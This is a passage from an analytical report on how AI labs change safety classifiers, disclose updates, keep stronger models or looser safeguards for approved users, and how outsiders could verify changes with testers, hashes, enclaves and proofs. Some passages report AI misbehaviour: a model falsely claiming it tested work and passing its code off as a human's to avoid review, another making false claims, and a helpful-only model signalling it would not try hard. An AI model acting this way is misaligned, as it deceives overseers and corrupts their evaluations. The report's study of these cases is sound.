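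The September figure of 60% combines a more accurate classifier with a looser policy. Anthropic's summary says there are 60% fewer false positives, but the later text says Claude Code users can expect around 60% fewer *interventions* per session, partly because Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic does not separate the two effects, so suppose, hypothetically, that 30 of every 100 earlier interventions had blocked that kind of work. The policy change alone would remove those 30. To bring the total down to 40, the classifier would have to cut the other 70 by about 43%, a smaller gain in accuracy than the 60% in the summary.

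The baseline also matters. The launch post compares Fable 5.1 with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", presumably those in force since July. If July's classifier had doubled interventions from 100 to 200, a 60% cut would leave 80, only a fifth below the June level. Anthropic says in the system card that it expects significantly fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch in June, but it gives no percentage for that comparison.

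The system card gives the best account of method in any of the three cases, and it is much more informative than "our testing". For defensive programming, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity-related traffic from two older models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and had an AI grader pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5. However, the grader may mislabel sessions, and people may bring different work to Fable than to the older models. The classifiers also caught essentially every harmful request in Anthropic's set. That is reassuring about known kinds of attack, but attackers will try to find one the set doesn't contain.

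The launch post's benchmark scores don't isolate the effect of the new safeguards, because Fable 5.1 also had new weights. On the programming test Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5 scored 42.0%, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Judging by the last two scores, the remaining safeguards lower the score by about five points. Without a Mythos 5 score on the same test, outsiders can't tell how much of the 13.8-point gain over Fable 5 came from looser safeguards.

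The post also treats blocked tasks inconsistently. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Fable 5 got zero for any task on which a safeguard intervened, but an Opus model finished such tasks for Fable 5.1. This difference in scoring may explain part of the rise from 17.1% to 31.4%, but it is unlikely to explain most of it. If the substitute did as well as Opus 5 does alone (26.9%), safeguards would have had to intervene on more than half of Fable 5's tasks to explain the whole rise. Anthropic's later *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a clearer default, under which scores for the company's newer models include safeguards unless otherwise noted.

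### Under 5% of sessions, 36% of questions

When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, based on early data. A June test seems to contradict this. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports that Fable 5 blocked 43 of 120 academic questions (36%), while Opus 4.8 answered all of them.

The questions came from MMLU, a public collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The tester took the first 15 from each of eight subjects and sent every question to Claude Code as a separate request.

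| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

This is weak evidence by the usual standards. The write-up has no named author, and it describes one run through one interface. Fifteen questions per subject also leave wide margins of error. A classifier that blocked 18% of computer-security questions would still let all 15 through about 5% of the time. The write-up emphasizes that high-school biology did worse than virology, but if the classifier had treated the two subjects alike, a gap that large would appear about one time in ten.

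The main result is still believable because it matches what Anthropic said it had done. The launch post warned that most biology and chemistry requests would fall back. A classifier that blocked a question about giraffes and natural selection was working roughly as Anthropic intended at the time, although the write-up calls the blocks a "mis-fire". The rate is still 36% (32 of 90) without virology and the other subject the tester expected the classifier to flag.

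Both percentages can be right because they have different denominators. Suppose 70 of 1,000 ten-request sessions each include one question about biology, chemistry or medicine. The classifier blocked 43 of 60 such questions in the June test, counting virology. At that rate, it would block about 50 of these 70. The table shows how those blocks would look to different people, and what an 85% cut would do.

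| What the rate is a share of | Before | After an 85% cut |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 0.5% | 0.08% |
| All sessions | 5% | 0.75% |
| Life-science and chemistry questions | 71% | 11% |

A company that reports the middle row and a biology teacher who complains about the bottom row are describing the same classifier. The 36% is no more representative than the 5%, because it depends on the tester's decision to take half the questions from those subjects. The most useful figure for a customer is the rate for their own kind of work, which none of Anthropic's three notices gives in the text.

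The effect of a block also depended on the interface. In the June test, blocked questions returned errors, whereas someone using a Claude app would have received an answer from the older model, Opus 4.8. According to the write-up, one such error could halt a larger job that Claude had divided among several agents.

Despite its faults, the test is a rare public record of how the original classifier behaved, and it is easy to repeat because the questions are public. If the August claim holds for this kind of question, the 23 blocks in high-school biology and college medicine should fall to three or four. Finding 15 blocks in a repeat test would be good evidence against the claim, even with so few questions.

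### Updates at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI sometimes publishes a full card for a fairly small release. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) compares the new programming model with its immediate predecessors and reports how often each refused or gave a deliberately limited answer on one biology test. The rate was 0.1% for GPT-5.2-Codex, 8.3% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 30% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI explains that these refusals and limited answers caused an apparent dip in GPT-5.2 Thinking's score. Without the 30% figure, a reader might have concluded that the model was less capable in biology.

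When OpenAI assesses whether a model is dangerous, it counts refusals as correct answers so that a cautious model doesn't appear less capable than it is. A model that refuses 30% of questions and gets 80% of the rest right would score 56% if refusals count as failures and 86% if they count as successes. The higher figure is safer for judging risk, but it would mislead a customer who wanted to know how often the model would help.

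OpenAI is less thorough when it updates a model without renaming it. Its release notes on the 2026 updates to GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant record when something changed, which helps testers, but they include no before-and-after scores to show whether anything besides tone and phrasing changed.

At Google, a dated name has not always guaranteed a fixed model. In May 2025, the company redirected requests for the March 25 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro to a version released on May 6. It announced the redirection, but programmers who had chosen the dated name to avoid changes still got a different model. Anthropic's written promise about model IDs is firmer than Google's assurance that stable models usually don't change, and Anthropic's notices about classifiers are more detailed than OpenAI's release notes. No company's routine notices include enough information to check a claim that quality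 has stayed the same.

### What disclosure laws require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, including summarizing their catastrophic risk assessments in the report. A system card can serve as the report.

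The act doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a change qualifies. Because the act defines a frontier model by its training, adding a classifier that doesn't change the weights probably doesn't count. On that reading, Anthropic could introduce July's stricter classifier without publishing a new report. Extra safety training changes the weights, so it might count, depending on its extent and the developer's own criteria. Even then, the report would have to cover catastrophic risk but could omit a drop in ordinary programming or chemistry scores.

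SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. That ban would not normally cover a false denial that a model had become worse at writing code. General laws against deceiving consumers might apply, but a regulator would still need evidence that the denial was false.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's approach, including required reports on new and substantially modified models. Its main addition is a shorter deadline for developers to report serious safety incidents, 72 hours compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A false positive that prevents someone from debugging a website doesn't count as a safety incident under either law.

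The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show compliance with the AI Act. Anthropic uses one document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, for both the code and SB 53. Signatories must update their report to the EU's AI Office when something materially undermines their reasons for considering a model's risks acceptable. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, they must update the report before releasing the changed model.

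A classifier can matter under this test because it may be one of the reasons a company considers the risk acceptable. Loosening a classifier, as Anthropic did in August and September, could require an updated report if the extra risk was large enough. Tightening one, as it did in July, would probably not require one, because it would make the product worse for some users but would hardly undermine the case that it was safe. The code therefore gives the least help to the people most likely to suspect suppression.

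The code also requires companies to keep old versions of their technical documentation for ten years after a model reaches the market. Those versions could help the AI Office determine what a company had said about a model before an update, but the public has no right to see them. The duty also doesn't cover every sentence of a public system card, so it would not necessarily have preserved the passage Anthropic replaced on June 11.

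The laws cover models that a company uses only internally, but mostly without requiring public disclosure. Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades its overseers. The developer must also send summaries of its assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law, and the act doesn't require developers to publish a list of internal models or their test scores. In the EU, a recital to the AI Act suggests that the act's duties for general-purpose models do not apply to purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights.

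### A notice that outsiders could check

These laws all allow a company to publish more than they require. The table shows an example notice for an imaginary biology update, with invented figures.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Part changed | Biology classifier, version 3 to version 4; weights, system prompt and default effort unchanged |
| Place and time | All apps and the API, from 16:00 UTC on August 7 |
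| Change of policy | None; the list of blocked topics is the same |
| Fallback model | Opus 4.8 before, Opus 5 after |
| Harmless requests tested | 10,000 from July, labelled by two biologists; 7,000 blocked before, 1,050 after |
| Harmful requests tested | 2,000 written by outside testers; 10 missed before, 16 after |
| Share of real use affected | 3.1% of sessions and 0.4% of requests before; 0.9% and 0.1% after |
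| Effect on ordinary work | Scores on the same science and programming tests before and after, with fallbacks counted and with blocks counted as failures |
| Earlier wording | Links to the previous notice and system card, with changed passages marked |

A reader could work out from these entries that harmless blocks fell by 85% and that the miss rate rose from 0.5% to 0.8%. That increase is small enough to be chance, so the company could reasonably say that protection had not measurably weakened. The separate line for policy would also avoid the confusion in September's 60% figure, which combines newly permitted work with better detection.

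Publishing the harmful requests could help attackers, so there is good reason to publish only counts and let a trusted outside body see the examples. This is practical, since the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards both before and after the June 30 change. Anthropic reported its view that both were "extraordinarily strong" but gave no results, and strength against attackers doesn't measure how many harmless requests a classifier blocks.

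The harmless requests are much easier to share. A company could write a few hundred new ones that resemble its private sample and publish them with the results from the old and new classifiers. Customers could then run them through the live product within hours of the announcement. They would still have to trust the company's results for the old classifier, unless someone had tested it before the change or the company kept it available for a few weeks.

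## The gap between the models labs use and the models the public gets

An update notice compares what customers receive now with what they received before. Many people who suspect suppression are making a different comparison, between the product they pay for and something better that they believe the company keeps for itself or for a favoured few. Often something better does exist, for one of four reasons:

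- The lab has a stronger model that it has not released.
- Approved customers get the same model, or a close relative, with fewer safeguards.
- The lab tested one variant in public and released another.
- The lab's staff use a different build of the product.

Each of these gaps can make people suspect a degradation that didn't happen, and each weakens a check that might have caught a real one. The gaps themselves aren't degradation, because a customer can get less than someone else without getting less than they did last month.

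### Models still inside the lab

Every model is used inside the lab before release, if only for testing. Anthropic reported "extensive internal use" of Claude Mythos 5 before the June 2026 launch and concluded from it that the model was not close to replacing its researchers. In one case, Claude said it had tested a piece of work from end to end when it had not. In another, it tried to pass its code off as a human's to avoid a second review.

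Many OpenAI employees get models before the public does and have no token limits, according to the technology publication Every. An engineer there can set several agents to work on the same list of bugs without thinking about the cost. These employees have a better product than subscribers do, even when the model's weights are identical.

Labs sometimes publish results from models that most readers can't use. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 10, 2026) introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a security model for vetted customers. OpenAI had been using the model since its training ended. It had found two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and more than 400 vulnerabilities in the core of a popular operating system.

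A few days earlier, OpenAI had said it was delaying a model, Astra, because it reached critical hacking abilities in safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). By November, OpenAI listed GPT-6 Astra among its general models, so the delay lasted about three months at most. After that, the gap was in the safeguards. Ordinary customers got Astra with the standard ones, while only organisations with OpenAI's higher level of security approval got reduced refusals.

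Anthropic released its Mythos models in a similar way. In early June 2026, about 200 groups had access to a model the company had called too dangerous for the general public, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Most had joined through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for organisations that defend critical software. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, the company held back a general release because it needed safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. A week later it released Fable 5, which avoided the problem by sending cybersecurity requests to an older model.

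Labs don't always choose who gets access to their models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The June order restricting Anthropic's models covered foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic.

These gaps make it easy to suspect that a lab has weakened its public model. Someone may read that an OpenAI model found hundreds of flaws in an operating system, then watch ChatGPT fail to fix a small website. The use of two different models would explain this more simply than OpenAI having weakened ChatGPT.

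This gap also makes suppression hard to rule out. If the Astra that customers received was worse at some ordinary task than the Astra OpenAI tested in August, the loss happened before outsiders had a baseline. Outsiders can't start before-and-after tests or change detection until release day, and the public learns little about internal models from disclosure laws.

However, an unreleased model is not necessarily better, and holding back a worse one can benefit customers. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, including notes on models in development. According to *Inside Claude Code*, the eighth version of a model code-named Capybara made false or exaggerated claims about 30% of the time, compared with 16.7% for an earlier version.

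### Fewer safeguards for approved customers

A request to find vulnerabilities in a piece of code could come from the code's owner or from a thief. OpenAI gave this ambiguity as its reason for starting a trusted-access programme in February 2026. If a company can't tell the purpose of a request from its wording, it can check who is asking instead, and relax its safeguards for the people it trusts.

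By late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both had several levels of access for security work. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a guide for applicants, and OpenAI's description of its Daybreak programme.

| Level | Who can apply | What approval changes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Fewer blocks on malware analysis, incident response and checking vulnerabilities |
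| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Also allows authorised break-in tests and building exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Also allows high-risk tests of systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on newer general models, and access to GPT-5.6-Cyber |

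Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days. An individual needs a photo ID and a description of their security work. A penetration-testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs evidence such as a recognised accreditation or recent credit for finding a vulnerability. Anthropic reviews each Specialized Access application with the US government. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* adds that the company is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and that it considers whether somebody could force an applicant to hand over access.

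All three Anthropic levels include Mythos models, so by the autumn individual bug hunters had access to a more restricted form of the type of model that reached about 200 groups in June.

OpenAI and Anthropic have separate arrangements for biology. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to have a verifiable identity and a research purpose that fits their institution. OpenAI concedes in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. Anthropic has a Life Sciences Verification Program.

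Approval doesn't remove every restriction. Daybreak's reduced refusals are off by default, and a customer with only Blue access can use them on GPT-6 Sol but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol or GPT-6.2 Astra. A security analyst who switches to one of the newer models may therefore get more refusals from a stronger model, and could easily mistake OpenAI's access policy for a decline in the model.

In August, OpenAI measured how often the model at each access level completed advanced security requests, such as getting past a login system. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, which removes the system-level screening. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built by training Sol further, completed 95.0%.

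The half-point difference may understate how much the screening can block, because Sol's training makes it refuse most of these requests even without screening. If OpenAI had retrained the model and left the screening on, the completion rate might have stayed just as low. Testing GPT-5.6-Cyber with standard screening would supply this missing combination and show how much the screening and Sol's training could each block alone.

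The same announcement shows that the restricted model isn't better at everything. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol at finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes partly to shorter, less detailed reports. Sol with Blue access also did best on ExploitBench under the standard limit of 300 turns. A customer without access to GPT-5.6-Cyber still lacks some permissions and some specialised skill.

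Anthropic's restricted and public products share weights, as the paired scores for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 showed. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports both models' scores on one scientific benchmark, 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 74.6% for Fable 5.2. For the two cybersecurity tests and a protein-design test, it reports only the Mythos score. A Fable customer can't tell from these results how much the safeguards reduce performance in the subjects where they intervene most.

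Even a full set of paired scores would not show the effect of a limit in the weights that both versions share. Anthropic may have put Fable 5.2's limit on AI research skills there. Measuring the effect of that limit would require a version trained without it, such as one that Anthropic's own researchers might use.

Access levels also complicate outside testing. Two people can send the same prompt to the same model name on the same day and get different answers because their accounts have different access levels, which can start a rumour. A tester with an approved account can honestly report that nothing has changed while customers on ordinary accounts face a stricter classifier. Testers should state their access level along with the model ID and effort setting.

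### The Llama 4 leaderboard entry

A genuine public score can mislead when a lab tests one variant of a model and releases another. On April 5, 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download. In the announcement, Meta reported a score of 1417 on the voting site Arena, then called LMArena, which put Maverick in second place. Meta disclosed in the small print that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", which it had tuned for conversation and did not include in the release.

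Users soon noticed that the downloaded model wrote differently from the one on the site. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a customised model. It published more than 2,000 of the contests so people could read the answers, and said it would update its rules. Arena then added the version Meta had released, which ranked 32nd.

People who found Maverick worse than advertised were right, because the advertised score came from a different model that they never received. Meta had not degraded the downloadable model after release. The cause would have been much harder to establish for a hosted model, because users could not have downloaded the weights and compared the answers themselves.

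Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an analysis of about two million Arena contests. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in the run-up to Llama 4's release. Arena let developers test models privately and publish only the result they chose. They also estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena contest data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. In one experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

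Arena replied that any developer could test models before release, and that it was not unfair if some chose to test more often than others. It said votes cast after release would correct a lucky early score. It also objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions marked by an AI judge, so the 112% gain was not a gain on Arena itself. That objection is fair, but the experiment still suggests that the data helps developers train for the kind of question Arena's visitors ask. Some of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised, but the Maverick episode supports their main concern.

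Suppose a company tests 27 equally good variants, and chance alone gives each score a standard error of 10 points. The best score will be about 20 points too high on average. On Arena's scale, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of contests, so luck has a modest effect, and fresh votes would gradually remove it. The problem with Maverick was that its score belonged to a different model, which fresh votes for the tested variant can't correct.

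Arena later promised that if a developer had tested many variants at once, it would mark the score as provisional until enough new votes had arrived. It also promised to show more clearly which models it had retired. These changes make selection easier to see, but a developer can still try many versions in private, so readers need confirmation that the named entry is the model they can use.

### What the staff use

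A company can fail to notice a fault because its employees don't use the product it sells. In autumn 2025, users complained that OpenAI's Codex had become worse around the launch of a new model. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), the Codex team's account, says there was "no immediate evidence from our own usage". For the length of the investigation, OpenAI moved all its employees to the set-up that customers had. It also removed over 60 feature flags, which turn a change on for some users and off for others, and planned to remove 80 more.

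The team found several small faults but no single large one. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, so OpenAI took it out of service. Repeatedly summarising a long conversation lowered quality. A programming error made the model switch languages mid-answer in under 0.25% of sessions. Tibo says a better tool for reporting bad sessions was especially valuable, so customers' reports may have helped more than the change in what staff used.

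In spring 2026, a fault in Claude Code kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. Two experiments made the fault hard to reproduce, and one of them, which Anthropic says concerned message queues, ran only for staff. The case shows how a difference between internal and public builds can hide a problem. Anthropic promised that more employees would use the public build but set no target. Even if every employee had already been using it, they might have missed the fault, because the other experiment, a change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning, hid it in that build too. OpenAI's move covered everybody but was temporary.

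The leaked code contained several features that were switched off in the public build, including an agent that would run constantly in the background. Ralabs' *What Anthropic accidentally taught us about building with AI* says that staff and customers also had different system prompts. The customer version told Claude to "go straight to the point, be extra concise", while the staff version contained fuller advice on clear writing. This evidence is thin because Ralabs was interpreting the code of a product it had no part in making.

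Ralabs thinks those two prompts differed because Anthropic was trying out new instructions on staff before giving them to everyone, though a customer could reasonably suspect that the company was keeping the better answers for itself. The history of another instruction supports Ralabs's explanation. According to Ralabs, the code leaked at the end of March already included the 25-word limit that Anthropic gave customers in mid-April and soon withdrew. Staff apparently used this worse instruction first, during the weeks of internal testing.

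How strongly an employee's denial counts as evidence against a fault also depends on which build they use, even if they are honest. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose users' reports have put the probability of a fault at 50%, and staff never report a fault that isn't there. If staff use the public build and would notice a real fault 60% of the time, their failure to notice anything lowers the probability to about 29%. If they use another build and would notice the fault only 10% of the time, the probability falls only to about 47%.

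### Why tests without safeguards can score too low

Even after a lab removes a model's safeguards, tests may underestimate what the model can do. Anthropic trained a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5 not to refuse requests. It had another Claude model check 2,440 records of dangerous-capability tests, 1,700 of them from the helpful-only version, for signs of holding back.

Researchers read the nine records that the checker flagged. In six, the helpful-only model considered refusing but went ahead. In two, it wrote that it did not intend to try very hard to design DNA that could evade safety screening. In the ninth, it made a harmless decision not to game a benchmark. Anthropic saw no clear loss of quality and thinks this behavior is unlikely to have affected its conclusions much.

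Eight records out of 1,700 is under 0.5%, but this kind of check is more likely to miss reluctance that doesn't appear in the model's written output. It is safer, then, to treat the underlying score as a minimum. If that score is too low, the difference between it and the as-served score will understate how much ability the public product withholds.

### How suspicious a gap should look

Some argue that the gap is itself suspicious because labs can benefit from it. A lab that keeps its best model to itself can use it to build the next one, and a lab that chooses its trusted customers can favour some businesses over others. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how access to models has become a competitive advantage for security firms. Constellation Research's *Fable 5 and the Shift From Model Capability to Capability Governance* (2026) accepts that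 strong models need safeguards but objects to the company making these decisions privately.

These are good reasons to want outside scrutiny of labs' decisions, but they are weak evidence that any particular model has been suppressed. An honest lab would also have unreleased models, because it has to test them before release. It would probably try new features on staff before customers, and might give verified defenders tools that it withheld from unverified users. If a gap is as likely at an honest lab as at a dishonest one, someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that a lab is dishonest should still think so after finding a gap.

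A gap would be stronger evidence of dishonesty if the company hid it, or if it widened after release without a new model or announced policy to explain it. The same would be true if competitors lost access while similar customers kept it. Meta's gap is more troubling than Anthropic's gap between Fable and Mythos because Meta disclosed its experimental variant only in small print, while Anthropic was open about the difference.

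Each gap needs its own comparison:

| Gap | What to compare | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model | The internal model and the best public model on the same date | Tasks, harness, effort and token budget |
| Approved access | An ordinary account and an account at each access level | Prompts, model, harness and date |
| Variant tested in public | The tested variant and the version people can use | Questions, judges and system prompt |
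| Staff build | The staff and public builds, side by side | Model and tasks, including sessions left idle |

Outsiders can already do part of the comparison between approved and ordinary access. A researcher who qualifies for Anthropic's Defense Access could, if the programme's rules allow it, run the same harmless security tasks on an approved account and an ordinary one, and count how many are blocked on each. Arena can compare two variants of a model if the developer supplies both.

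The other two comparisons need the lab's help. A lab could compare its staff and public builds every week and report the difference, along with the share of employees who use the public one. For an unreleased model, it could record the model's scores and the date when staff begin using it, then publish both at release. Customers would then learn how many months behind the lab they had been, and whether the released version was less capable than the one staff had used.

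## Evidence that does not rest on the lab's word

Even if a lab published scores for its internal model, its staff build and every access level, readers would have to take those scores on trust. Releasing the weights would let outsiders check many of them, but competitors could then copy the model and anyone could strip out its safeguards. Independent testing, cryptographic commitments, trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs allow some checking while the weights stay secret, but each still requires the public to trust someone, such as the tester or the chip maker.

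### Testers with access to both versions

To find out what an update did, an outside tester needs the old and new weights and the old and new classifiers, in every combination. The lab keeps the old version running for a few weeks and lets the tester publish without its approval. The tester runs the same tasks on each combination, following the retest protocol described earlier. The scores might look like this (all invented, in percentages):

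| | Classifiers off | Old classifiers | New classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 82 | 80 | 74 |
| New weights | 80 | 78 | 72 |

Customers would see only a drop from 80 to 72. The full table shows that the new weights account for two points of the drop and the stricter classifiers for the other six.

This kind of test needs staff time, computing power and the lab's consent, but no new technology. Readers have to trust the tester's skill and independence. They also have to trust the lab to supply the versions that customers use. The tester can partly check this by sending some of the same tasks from ordinary accounts and comparing the answers statistically.

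The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had part of this access when it tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards in June 2026. Anthropic reported CAISI's verdict in one sentence of a blog post, without giving the method, number of attempts or success rate, and did not refer readers to a CAISI report. Even full results might have left out the loss in debugging performance that Mercor measured in July, because CAISI was judging the safeguards' strength.

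In the same post, Anthropic promised government partners early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to share the new safeguards it builds after serious jailbreaks so the government can test them independently. This access could be enough for the test above. But the promises are about security, and Anthropic did not commit to publishing the results or to keeping old versions available for comparison.

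Other testers have published more. In November 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) and CAISI's predecessor released a joint report comparing an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the previous version in biology, cybersecurity and software development. In August 2025, METR, a non-profit that measures how well models work on their own, published its methods and scores for OpenAI's GPT-5. It disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text, so readers could take that into account. But these testers mostly look for dangerous abilities, and would have little reason to check whether a model had become worse at accounting.

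### Commitments made before the update

Cryptographic commitments use hashes to guard against two kinds of cheating. The lab may suspect that a tester who reports a drop picked the questions afterwards, and users may suspect that the lab supplied a different model if the tester reports no drop.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a hash usually written as 64 characters. For the word "hello" it begins 2cf24dba, and for "Hello" it begins 185f8db3. Anyone with the same file gets the same hash, but nobody has published a practical way to find a second file with that hash, or to work backwards from the hash to the file. A lab that suspects a tester of using a certain public question list can still check its guess by hashing the list and comparing the two hashes. The tester prevents this by adding a long random number,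 called a salt, to the file before hashing it.

Suppose a lab plans an update for August 10:

1. On August 1, a tester publishes the hash of a file containing 2,000 new questions, the answers, the scoring code and a salt.
2. On the same day, the lab publishes the hash of the snapshot it is serving.
3. On August 10, the lab releases the update and publishes the new snapshot's hash.
4. On August 11, the tester publishes the file. Anyone can hash it and confirm that it dates from August 1.
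5. The lab shows both sets of weights to an inspector bound by a confidentiality agreement. The inspector hashes them, compares the results with the published hashes, and runs the questions on each.

The old snapshot gets 1,600 questions right and the new one 1,540. The update changed 130 answers from right to wrong and 70 from wrong to right. If the update had made no difference, the 200 changes would have split roughly evenly, and the gap between the two groups would have had a standard deviation of about 14. The actual gap is 60, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

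The order of the steps matters. A lab that saw the questions before finishing the update could train the new snapshot on them, and a tester who waited for the update before choosing questions could try 20,000 and keep the 2,000 that showed the biggest drop in performance. Hashing even several hundred gigabytes of weights takes only minutes. The inspector is the harder part, because the public must still trust them to run the test honestly.

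Publishing the questions also makes them unusable in later tests. With a Merkle tree, the tester can reveal some questions and keep the rest secret. The tester hashes each question, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats until one hash remains. If it publishes that last hash for a set of 2,048 questions, it can later reveal any one of them and prove that it was in the set by supplying 11 other hashes. It could reveal 200 questions after each update and keep the rest for later. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) suggest a related use, in which a lab publishes only the hash of a private benchmark and reports the scores of successive models on it. Outsiders would know that the questions had stayed the same but couldn't judge their quality.

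A hash identifies a file but gives no information about how the model behaves. Converting the weights to another number format produces a new hash even if the model's answers barely change. The lab in the example could also have served its customers from a third file that it never committed to.

### Hardware that signs what it ran

A chip can replace the inspector. Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, whose memory the computer's owner can't read. The chip hashes the software that starts inside the enclave and signs the hash with a secret key that never leaves the chip. Anyone can check this signed statement, called an attestation, with the manufacturer's public key.

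Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves to test a model when the lab and the auditor don't trust each other:

1. The enclave attests to the software it has started, and each side checks the attestation.
2. The lab sends its weights and the auditor sends its test, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
3. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that links the hashes of the weights and the test to the score. The statement goes into a public log.
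4. When a customer later sends a prompt, an enclave checks that the model's hash matches the log. It returns the answer with a signed statement covering the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit score.

To check an update, the lab and auditor would repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new weights and the same test.

The prototype ran a compressed 8-billion-parameter Llama model at 1.84 tokens a second on Amazon's ordinary processors, compared with 202 on a graphics chip (GPU). It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. The figure of 21.7 times in the paper's introduction compares an ordinary processor with a GPU but leaves out the enclave, which roughly doubles the cost. The compressed model scored 51.4% on the MMLU exam questions, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one. An auditor who tested the full model before an update and a compressed version after it would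 therefore find a large drop from compression that customers never experienced.

Newer GPUs also have enclaves, and the performance penalty is much smaller. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that Nvidia's H100 processed 4–8% fewer tokens in confidential mode. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that the penalty on the later H200 shrank as batches and inputs grew, and that checking the attestation caused no measurable slowdown. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured a penalty of 1–3% on the B200 with careful configuration, but 30–40% with standard software. A provider that loses 2% of its speed needs about 2% more chips to serve the same customers, while one that loses 35% needs 54% more. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company, which benefits from a low figure, but they made paired runs on one machine and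 changed only the confidential settings, a test that others with a B200 could repeat.

Customers have to trust the chip's maker, the chip's firmware and its resistance to attack. Schnabl and colleagues note that researchers have broken into enclaves in several ways, including through memory attacks and signals that leak from the hardware. A lab could run the same audit on chips from several makers and let customers choose which attestation to believe. However, the lab would then be trusting every maker with its weights, and one broken enclave could leak them.

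Somebody also has to read the attested program. If the code sends questions about chip design to a weaker model, the hardware will still sign a correct hash of that code. The attestation is useful only if the code is public or an inspector has approved it.

The variety of chips is another obstacle. In a video for investors, partly transcribed by Willison, Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown says that Claude runs on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that this kind of attestation works only on certain GPUs, and not on TPUs or Trainium. Google does use remote attestation in Private AI Compute, which runs on TPUs, so the limitation may not be permanent. Customers would still need attestation on every type of chip that might handle their requests, because a lab could otherwise send the requests whose answers it wanted to weaken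 to chips without attestation.

### Proving a score with secret weights

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. In this case, the statement is that weights with a certain hash give a certain answer to a certain question, and the secret is the weights. South and colleagues used zkSNARKs, a compact type of proof that anyone can check without contacting the prover. Their method has five steps:

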